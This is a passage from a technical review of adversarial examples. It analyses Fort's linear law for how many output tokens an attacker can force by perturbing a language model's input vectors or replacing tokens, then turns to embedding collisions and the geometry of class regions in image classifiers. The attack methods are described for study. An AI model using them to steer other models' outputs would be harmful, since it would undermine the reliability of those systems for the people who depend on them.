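| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The paper's summary gives a resistance of about 16 to 25 across model sizes and families. The five Pythia models roughly fit that range, but the other three models are above it. Phi-1 has vectors of the same size as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia but allows only a third as much control, so something besides dimension has a large effect. The number of controlled tokens also doesn't grow exactly linearly with the number of vectors, a. Four vectors controlled 6.5 times as many tokens as one on Phi-1,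 and eight controlled 6.3 times as many as one on TinyStories.

### Replacing tokens instead of vectors

An attacker who can only type text controls far fewer bits than one who can change the embedding vectors. One token from Pythia's vocabulary carries about 16 bits, while its vector in the smallest Pythia model has 8,192. If control depends only on the number of input bits, replacing a token should be about 0.2% as effective as changing its vector.

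Fort tested this on the smallest Pythia model by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeping the best one. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one output token and about 33 to force four. Overall, each replaced token controlled about 0.12 output tokens, 1/200 as many as a vector did. The prediction was off by a factor of 2.6, which is small compared with this 200-fold difference.

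In bits, the token attack was more efficient, needing 8.3 input bits per output bit instead of 21.7. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors. The way of counting may also explain part of the difference, since the model may not use all 16 bits of each number. The greedy search could also have missed better combinations of tokens, in which case token attacks are even more efficient than measured.

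### No limit on the size of the change

These experiments measure how much an attacker can control, but not how small the change can be, because Fort optimised the perturbations without limiting their size. In one printed example, the attack changes 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a token's vector, by amounts from 0.07 to 8.2, to make the model answer an arithmetic question with "turtle". The example doesn't include the original values, so readers can't judge how large the changes are relative to them.

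Without a limit on perturbation size, the law doesn't distinguish a fragile system from a robust one. The thumbnail encoder, for example, follows the law even though no imperceptible attack on it exists. An attacker who may repaint whole blocks of the picture sets exactly three outputs per block, so control grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Testing the dimensional explanation of small perturbations would require measuring κ again under a series of perturbation budgets, which none of the later tests described below did.

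### Later tests of the linear law

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar experiment while studying text compression. They placed a trainable vector in front of a frozen language model and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one vector could store up to 1,568 tokens. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one vector stored up to 512 tokens and 16 vectors stored 7,168, so capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors.

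That model could store 512 tokens of book text but only 316 tokens of random words. The two amounts were almost equal when measured in bits of uncertainty removed, at about 2,100 and 2,300. Text takes up less of the vector when the model can already predict much of it.

These figures also allow a rough check of Fort's resistance. Dividing the vector's size in bits, at 16 bits per number, by the bits removed for random words gives 25 to 30 for three Pythia models and 14 to 15 for three Llama models, whose vectors have 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. Capacity is therefore roughly proportional to vector size within the Llama family, but the ratio differs between families. Kuratov and colleagues also found that the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters stored less than the one with 1.4 billion, and Fort had found the larger model harder to control.

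Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a linear limit by counting. Suppose every number in an input vector lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. Each number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and a vectors of d numbers have at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(da) distinguishable settings. A model that always picks the most probable next token produces one output for each setting. There are V^t sequences of t tokens, so the attacker can reach all of them only if

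t ≤ a · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond this length, the share of sequences that any input can produce shrinks exponentially.

Meyer and colleagues tested eleven models with the method of Kuratov and colleagues, but required an exact match. On Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost perfectly linearly as the number of vectors increased from one to five, both for book text and for random tokens. Across seven models, the simplest version of the limit was 8 to 20 times the measured growth per vector for book text. Accounting for the shape of the region that the embeddings occupy, and for each token's unequal share of it, reduced this to 5 to 11 times. They note that Fort's results are similar and expect that their theory could be adapted to those results.

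The counting argument explains why control can't grow faster than linearly. But it only sets an upper limit, which would also hold for a model that no small perturbation could affect.

### Language models that keep every prompt distinct

Nikolaou and colleagues study the usual decoder-only language models, which read text from left to right. They prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final internal vector for the last token. This seems to contradict any claim that different prompts can collide.

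The proof treats the model's weights as the variables. For two fixed prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the weights are θ. If the model uses smooth components such as GELU, h is an analytic function, meaning it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two vectors differ, so h is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same final vector. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a final vector is also zero.

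The proof shows that training doesn't move the weights into the set where collisions occur, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weight space but can't flatten a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. This holds for any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The result is compatible with the invariance of dimension because it concerns a finite set of prompts. Finitely many points can stay distinct even in a single output dimension. A dataset is also finite, which is why the random projection could keep its points distinct and why the theorem about bijections didn't apply.

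The proof also concerns exact equality. It counts two vectors that differ in the tenth decimal place as distinct, although a system comparing embeddings by cosine similarity would treat them as the same. Gupta's meaningless strings outranked relevant passages at similarities far below 1, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked for collisions in practice by comparing the vectors of 100,000 prompts from ordinary text and code, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its vectors was below 0.000001, and found none. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

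These are strong tests of the theorem but weak evidence against adversarial near-collisions. The first test compared randomly sampled prompts, and the second varied only the last token of ten of them. Neither used an optimiser to search for unrelated prompts with nearly equal vectors, and such a search might find much closer pairs. Similarly, an image classifier that random noise almost never fools can still be easy to fool with a directed search.

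One known family of near-collisions consists of pairs of sequences that differ only in one extra repetition of the last token. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final vectors of two such sequences converge as the sequences grow longer. Eventually the difference is smaller than the computer's numerical precision, and the model can no longer distinguish the sequences. With lower precision, this happens at shorter lengths.

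Finite precision also makes exact collisions unavoidable for long prompts. The smallest Pythia model's final vector has 512 numbers, so if each number has 16 bits, the vector can take at most 2^8,192 values. There are more prompts of 525 tokens than that, so some must share a vector. The proof assumes exact real numbers, so it doesn't apply to the rounded ones that a computer stores.

The claim by Nikolaou and colleagues is also limited to sequences of tokens, so it doesn't cover continuous inputs. An attacker who can freely change the vectors of two tokens, as in Fort's experiments, controls twice as many numbers as the final vector contains. By invariance of dimension, some different inputs must then produce exactly the same final vector. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that transformer components can merge different vectors, and they leave vision transformers as an open problem.

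On a computer, an image encoder as large as ImageBind must give some different images exactly the same embedding. A 224-by-224 colour image with 256 brightness steps per value contains about 1.2 million bits. An embedding of 1,024 numbers contains 32,768 bits even at 32 bits per number, so on average a vast number of possible images share each embedding. Nearly all possible images are noise, however, and we can't tell from this count how far a photograph is from the nearest image with a chosen embedding.

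## Concept regions that fill the input space

In a March 2026 preprint, Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently classifies as, say, a cat, and find that it is nearly the dimension of the whole input space. Photographs of real cats vary in far fewer ways, a gap that the researchers call "exponential misalignment". Dimension alone doesn't show how far a photograph is from the nearest image that the network would classify differently, but the researchers try to connect the two. They argue that such a set extends into almost every part of the space, so a small perturbation is enough to turn any image into one that the network classifies as a cat.

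### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one concept its perceptual manifold. For a classifier that gives an image x the probability p(c | x) of belonging to class c, it is

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of pixel values (the m of earlier sections). The threshold of 0.9 is roughly the tested networks' average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes.

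CLIP gives no class probabilities, so its perceptual manifold for a sentence is the set of images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the sentence's embedding. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3, so the manifold for "a photo of a cat" leaves out most photographs of cats.

To sample a manifold, the researchers start from an image whose pixel values are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They adjust the pixels by gradient ascent on the log-probability of the class, or on the similarity to the sentence, and reset any value that leaves that range. They stop as soon as the image passes the threshold. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they repeated this search up to a million times per class.

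They then estimate the dimension of the samples with two methods. The participation ratio counts the axes along which the samples vary substantially. The two-nearest-neighbour method divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a set of dimension d, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d), so about 38% of the samples have a ratio above 1.05 when d = 20, and practically none do when d = 500. The method chooses the d that best fits the observed ratios.

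The estimates for networks with ordinary training were:

| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, manifold | Two nearest neighbours, photographs | Two nearest neighbours, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3,000 | 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
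| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 20 | over 130,000 | not estimated | not estimated |

The full-size CLIP experiment used descriptions of scenes, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and one string of random letters. The manifold for the random letters had about the same dimension as those for the scene descriptions, and the samples for every prompt looked like noise.

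### The distance to an ellipsoid

A high-dimensional set isn't necessarily close to every point, so Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random image x to a manifold with a simple shape. They assume the manifold is a filled ellipsoid that extends in d directions and is completely flat in the other D − d, like a disc in a room. Its centre c is a random point in the cube of possible images.

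Each pixel value of x and of c has a variance of 1/12, so the square of their difference averages 1/6. In the flat directions the ellipsoid covers none of this difference, which contributes (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and an ellipsoid with effective radius R covers the first R of it. The expected squared distance is therefore about

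(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In a simulation with D = 3,072, it fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For comparison, two random images have an average squared distance of 512.

In unsquared length, this is a fall from about 22 to 7. On images this small, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits a perturbation to a length of about 1.7 (a squared length of about 3). So even at full dimension, the manifold in this model is about four times farther away than a standard attack can reach.

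The distance also depends on the ellipsoid's size. When d equals D, the first term vanishes and only R matters. For example, a ball of radius 1 that has all 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared distance of about 470 from a random image, only slightly less than a single point does. The simulation used radii between 6 and 30, which the researchers chose to match a rough estimate of the manifold's volume. For those radii at full dimension, the formula gives about 11, while the simulation gave 50. The formula gives a lower value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which underestimates the distance left to cover in the narrow directions.

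When the ellipsoid is unlimited in its d directions, only the first term remains, and the model reproduces the earlier result for a random projection. If a match fixes 1,024 of 150,528 dimensions, the distance to it is 8% of the distance between two random images.

### Eighteen networks compared

If the account is right, networks that resist adversarial examples should have lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images should lie farther from those manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy.

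Both held. Averaged over the ten classes, the participation ratio fell from about 3,000 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from a noise image to the point where the search stopped rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still have a participation ratio about 25 times that of photographs.

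The samples also changed with robust accuracy. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a person can recognise some samples from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which were deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140). A network with 60% robust accuracy also gave some recognisable dogs and horses, at ratios of 307 and 289. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, all the samples looked like noise, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

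The frog class doesn't fit the theory well. In the network with 43% robust accuracy, its manifold has almost the full participation ratio, as in the standard network, which has a robust accuracy of 0%. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack on it fails, including attacks that would make the network classify it as a frog. If every image had a member of the frog manifold within the attack budget, the network's robust accuracy should be at most about 10%, since only a tenth of the test images are frogs. A participation ratio near the maximum evidently doesn't guarantee that a manifold is close to every image.

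The distances are upper bounds, because the search doesn't look for the nearest member of the manifold, and the bound is loose for the most robust networks. Given the usual spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10, an ordinary photograph has a squared distance of roughly 450 from a noise image. If the network recognises even one photograph of the class with 90% confidence, the manifold is closer to the noise image than the squared distance of 600 that the search covered.

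### What the starting noise contributes

Every sample begins as uniform noise, which varies equally in all D directions. If the search moves the samples only slightly, their participation ratio will be nearly the same as that of the noise, whatever the shape of the manifold. The standard network's samples moved very little, since the distances approach zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds.

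We can calculate what untouched noise would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when samples are few. Under certain assumptions it follows

1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where N is the number of samples, Q is the number of values measured in each, and γ is the ratio one would find with unlimited samples and unlimited values. For independent noise γ is unlimited, so the last term vanishes. A million noise images would therefore give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for full-size images. The reported values are about 3,000 and over 130,000. The CLIP value of 135,000 is slightly higher, and about 1.3 million noise images would produce it.

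The two-nearest-neighbour estimates are also close to those for noise. A random image is almost equally far from all the others, so its two nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it. A rough calculation for a million noise images, based on the small spread of these distances, gives an estimate of about 460 for CIFAR-10 and 3,450 for full-size images. Salvatore and colleagues report at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and at least 3,450 for CLIP.

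So we can learn little about the manifolds from the estimates for standard networks, except that a short search from noise reaches them. This would also explain why random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". It also weakens the claim that the manifold is close to every image because its dimension is high, since the high estimate may only reflect how close the manifold is to the starting images. The folded sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional but has a participation ratio of about 3 because it passes close to every point in the room.

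The appendices don't resolve this question. In one, the researchers start the search from natural images and find distances that correlate strongly with those from noise and are slightly shorter. This is good evidence that regions close to noise are also close to natural images, but the researchers don't report the dimension of these new samples. Another appendix plots the variances along the samples' axes, which for standard networks cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, 1/12.

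For robust networks, the samples move far enough to lose much of the noise's pattern of variation. But the participation ratio can fall steeply while the samples still vary in every direction. Suppose each sample kept all its noise and added a random amount of one shared pattern, with a variance equal to a tenth of the noise's total variance. The ratio would drop from 3,072 to about 116. A ratio of 250 may therefore reflect a few high-variance patterns rather than a manifold with only 250 dimensions.

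### Random slices through the input space

The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated the dimension of class regions without measuring the spread of samples. It took a training image from outside the target class, chose a random flat slice of d dimensions through it, and searched only within that slice for an image of the target class. Two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. If d* is the smallest slice dimension that reliably reaches the target class, the class region has about D − d* dimensions.

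For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50%, so every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. The researchers found no effect from changing the distribution that the starting image was drawn from. This answers part of the objection about noise, because a random slice through a photograph doesn't vary in all 3,072 directions.

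However, the method doesn't separate dimension from closeness either. For a region that isn't flat, it measures how large the region appears from the starting image. A ball of radius r whose centre is at distance L has an effective dimension of about D(r/L)². A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 counts as 768 dimensions from a distance of 2 and about 3,010 from a distance of 1.01. A high value can mean that the region is very close, very large, or both. The search also had no limit on how far it could move within the slice.

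Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph inside the region and moved outwards. Their algorithm moves a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a terrier. At each step, it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then adds a small correction to restore any confidence lost. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

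They show results for every pairing of five ImageNet photographs. The network also remained confident along the straight line between the goose and the false terrier, so the "goose" region has long arms that reach towards images of other classes. This evidence doesn't depend on starting from noise, and it supports the idea that the region passes close to everything. A network trained to resist adversarial examples gave similar results, although traces of the original photograph were sometimes visible. Robust training evidently doesn't confine a class to images that people would recognise as belonging to it.

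### Robust training as a common cause

The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their manifolds. Most were trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. That training could both raise robust accuracy and change where a search from noise ends up, in which case lower dimension would be a side effect of the training.

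The correlation between dimension and distance is partly an artifact of measuring both from the same searches. If a search stops almost immediately, the distance is near zero and the samples keep the high participation ratio of noise, whereas a search that goes far gives a large distance and more opportunity for the samples to acquire shared patterns.

Differences in confidence also complicate the comparison between robust and standard networks. On ImageNet, robust networks have an average confidence of only 60% to 70% on the images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often have 85% or more. Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for all networks on ImageNet. This is ordinary for a standard network but unusually high for a robust one, so the search has to go farther in a robust network for that reason alone. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence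 would remove this effect.

Among networks with ordinary training, Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation. Networks whose class regions had more dimensions were more accurate on images with random noise and 15 other kinds of corruption. Dimension also rose with network width and training set size, and fell when the researchers trained networks on random labels. Averaging the predictions of several networks, however, improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

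The two results can both be true, because resisting random noise is different from resisting an attacker, and the results also rely on different estimators. But they make it hard to treat low dimension as a general sign of a robust network. A more direct test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them.

### Dimension, volume and "exponential"

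Salvatore and colleagues reason that a network must assign exponentially more images to "cat" than people do, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Dimension alone doesn't imply this, since a cube with sides half as long as the input space's has the same 3,072 dimensions but only 1/2^3,072 of the volume.

A network can't give two classes a probability above 0.9 for the same image, so the ten CIFAR-10 manifolds don't overlap and each occupies, on average, at most a tenth of the input space. For the thousand ImageNet manifolds, the average is at most a thousandth of the space. The account is therefore wrong to suggest that each manifold fills nearly all of it. Every manifold can still have a participation ratio near the maximum, because the ratio measures spread, not volume.

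A better argument for the word "exponential" starts from distance. Suppose almost every noise image is within a squared distance of 3 of an image the network classifies as a cat, as the searches on standard networks suggest. Then two noise images about 512 apart in squared distance must have different cats nearby. The number of images that can all be about this far apart grows exponentially with D, and so does the number of different noise-like cats. But this argument assumes that noise images have cats nearby, so it can't explain why they do.

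The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The photographs in a dataset are only a sample of what people would call a cat. People would still call a photograph a cat after faint noise was added in any direction. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes the same point about classifiers. A robust classifier must be right everywhere in a thin tube around the data, and that tube has the full dimension of the input space even when the data do not. In the strict sense, then, the human category and the manifold of a perfectly robust network both have the maximum dimension.

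Even the participation ratio of recognisable images depends on which images we include. Adding independent noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise their ratio from 10 to about 40. Noise with four times that variance would raise it to about 230, close to that of the most robust networks, although with that much noise people might no longer recognise many pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10.

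Fort and colleagues report a much higher participation ratio for the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves, about 260 per class. They must have calculated it differently, because they also report that about 98 axes account for 90% of the variance, and the formula used by Salvatore and colleagues would then give a ratio of at most about 121. The value of 10 is therefore plausible, but it doesn't mean that cat photographs vary in only ten ways.

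People's categories may also lie closer together than the account assumes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to find small image changes and showed the changed images to people. The changes strongly altered which category people saw and could steer them towards a chosen one, whereas changes found with standard networks could not. In one test, the changes disrupted about 90% of people's judgements. The study leaves open whether such a change exists for every image and every target category.

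## Earlier explanations from image classifiers

Most explanations of adversarial examples were written for image classifiers, before the research on concept regions. Several rely on an error rate or a boundary between classes. An encoder has neither, so only part of each explanation may apply to embeddings.

### Many tiny changes that add up

At first, researchers suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too nonlinear and had overfitted their training data. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x, and an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The best perturbation d changes every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then changes by

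w·d = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_m|).

With weights of (2, −1, 3) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the sum rises by 0.6. The effect grows with the number of inputs. For a 224-by-224 colour image with weights of average size 0.01, a perturbation with ε = 8/255 changes the sum by 47. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change would be only 0.15 for Gaussian weights.

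To attack a whole network, the paper replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss and takes a single step of this kind, called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% on the altered digits. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

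If one straight step works so reliably, the network must be close to linear over that distance. When the researchers varied the step size ε for one digit, the class scores changed along nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. That persistence is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered among other inputs like the rational numbers among the reals.

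A comparison with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only to inputs near a stored point, also supports the linear explanation. The same attack made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that the researchers tried were hard to train.

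Linear models also give more extreme outputs the further an input lies from the training data. Of 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35%, the linear classifier for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. This was an early sign of the noise-like images later found in networks' concept regions.

The formula doesn't require a class boundary, so it also applies to embeddings. Each number in an embedding has its own weights, given by a row of the Jacobian, and the same sum gives the largest first-order change in that number. But the best perturbation for one output is rarely the best for another, and according to the paper, a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class. Linearity therefore explains why an embedding is sensitive, but finding how large a perturbation is needed to match a target embedding requires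 the full Jacobian.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin replied in 2016 that a linear classifier isn't automatically vulnerable, because its response to ordinary images can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a block of four and keep the same weight for each copy. The sum for the image and the effect of the perturbation both become four times as large, so the attacker needs the same ε as before.

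They proposed boundary tilting instead. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still pass close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary. Suppose one class lies at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the second coordinate hardly varies. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from each class. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 classifies the data equally well because x₂ stays near 0, but its distance from each class is only about 0.1.

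Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, give an example with real digits, although they use it to make a different point. They imagine two MNIST classifiers that misclassify every input beyond a flat boundary. The first boundary cuts across the direction in which digits vary most. It has 1% of digits beyond it, and the average digit is about 6.5 away from the error region. The second cuts across a direction with little variation and has only 0.01% of digits beyond it, but the average distance is 0.084. The second classifier makes a hundredth as many errors, yet an attacker needs a change only about 1/77 as long. We therefore can't infer from test accuracy how close the boundary is.

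Boundary tilting can be adapted to encoders, which have no decision boundary but can give large weights to directions in which photographs barely vary. Such an encoder would embed ordinary photographs sensibly, but adding a faint pattern along one of those directions would move their embeddings far. The thumbnail encoder described earlier is hard to fool because it uses the directions in which photographs vary most. One could test this explanation by comparing the input directions an encoder amplifies most with the main directions of variation among photographs. The explanation predicts sensitivity to small changes, but gives no reason to expect collisions between very different images.

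### Networks with random weights

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in 2021 that a small change to a typical input is enough to flip the sign of the output in ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. These networks are vulnerable without any training, whereas the boundary tilting explanation attributes the vulnerability to training. The proof relies on such networks being close to linear, so it supports the linear explanation.

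We can calculate the effect for a single unit with random weights w. The weights are unrelated to the image x, so |w·x| is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√m, where m is the number of input values. The shortest change to the image that reverses the sign of w·x has length |w·x|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√m. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 1/388 of the image's length.

The sign of an untrained network's output has no meaning, so flipping it isn't an error in the usual sense, and training could in principle remove the weakness. The result does show that an encoder's sensitivity doesn't have to be learned. For the random projection discussed earlier, with its 1,024 outputs, producing a match takes a change roughly √1,024 = 32 times as large as flipping a sign does. The changes that produced matches in ImageBind were several times smaller than that, so random weights can't fully explain the sensitivity of a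 trained encoder.

### Directions in which the data never vary

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples more to the geometry of the data. If photographs lie on a k-dimensional surface in an m-dimensional space, the surface has a codimension of m − k, which means that m − k perpendicular directions lead off it at every point. The training data contain no examples off the surface, so a network can classify every point on it correctly and still misclassify points very close to it.

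The researchers trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, then added coordinates that were zero for every example and so irrelevant to the task. As they added more of these coordinates, smaller perturbations were enough to fool the networks.

A likely reason is that training can't adjust the weights for those coordinates. The gradient for a weight in the first layer is proportional to the input it multiplies. If that input is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value, which then determines how the network responds to any change in that input. This would make the circles a special case of the result on random networks. Starting these weights at zero should remove much of the problem. In photographs, the variation in most directions is small but not zero, so training does adjust the weights.

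The researchers also measured the angle between each perturbation and the space of directions perpendicular to the circle. In the plane, where the codimension is 1, 88% of the perturbations came within 10 degrees of that space, compared with 11% of random directions. With a codimension of 500, 93% did, but so do almost all random directions, because nearly all of their length is perpendicular to the circle. So only the results for low codimension are evidence that attacks point away from the circle more than random directions do.

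The paper also shows that a classifier can resist adversarial examples even when the codimension is high. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, was right on almost all of the altered circle points, whatever the codimension. This is a weak test, because the researchers had designed those points to fool the networks. But they also prove that, with dense enough training data, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any perturbation up to a chosen length, as long as that length is less than half the gap between the classes. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled the classifier, but the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

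The codimension explanation largely applies to embeddings too. Training does little to constrain an encoder's outputs for inputs off the surface containing the training data, so its embeddings may change unpredictably there. But codimension alone doesn't make an encoder fragile. An encoder that outputs only an image's average brightness has inputs with the same codimension as ImageBind's, yet small changes to the image barely affect its output.

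### Two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a small error rate is enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. But when they moved a point along its sphere in the direction that raised the loss, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

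The explanation relies on the fact that almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole. This is because each coordinate on a sphere of radius 1 in m dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 0.045 for m = 500. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of this sphere and all of its errors are in a cap around one pole. To contain 1% of the points, the cap has to start 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.10. Most points are therefore only about 0.1 away from an error. On an ordinary circle, the average distance to an arc with 1% of the points is about 1.25.

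By a known theorem, no other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√m,

where p is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on 60 networks with three designs and five sizes of training set. In every case, the measured distance was close to the limit.

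The theorem does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero. The researchers also trained a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range (the paper gives the number as both 325 and 394). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* describes the experiment as showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples, which the result with unlimited data contradicts.

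Ordinary training can create adversarial examples in a network that had none. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

Real images don't fit the theorem as well. On MNIST, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3 for a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The paper's first hypothetical classifier has a slightly higher error rate, but its average distance is about 6.5. So the network's error rate alone doesn't explain why its errors are so close to the images.

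### Concentration of measure

The sphere result is a case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that contains at least half of the probability is close to nearly all the rest. For images of uniform random noise, the share of images further than ε from such a set is at most e^(−πε²), however many pixels they have. For ε = 2, this is less than 4 in a million. A change of length 2, spread over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters a typical pixel value by 1.3 brightness steps out of 255.

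Later theorems apply this to classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues considered images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian noise, and showed that every classifier of them is vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues allowed any distribution of images with a bounded density. If the region that a classifier assigns to the true class takes up less than half of all possible images, the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within length ε is at least

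1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

in the corrected form that *The Role of Input Dimensionality* gives. Here U is the highest density of the class, with uniform noise having a density of 1. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99%, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

But photographs of one class occupy a minute part of pixel space, which makes U enormous. The 2026 study on input dimensionality estimated the volume of this part by drawing the smallest box around a class's images, with its sides along the directions in which they vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−2.91m), with m = 27,648, so the sides of the box have a geometric mean of only 0.054. This volume may be an underestimate, because the study used only about 30,000 images per class, made by transforming 300 originals, and with so few images the narrowest sides look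 narrower than they are. A rough correction that treats the images as independent would lower the 2.91 by about 0.4.

With the published figure, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for a typical change of 0.96 per pixel value, which is close to turning black into white, so the guarantee is no use for photographs. Pal and colleagues, whose argument the study builds on, had shown that robust classifiers can exist if the classes are concentrated in small regions and far enough apart. The study confirmed the first condition but couldn't test the second.

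### What happens at higher resolution

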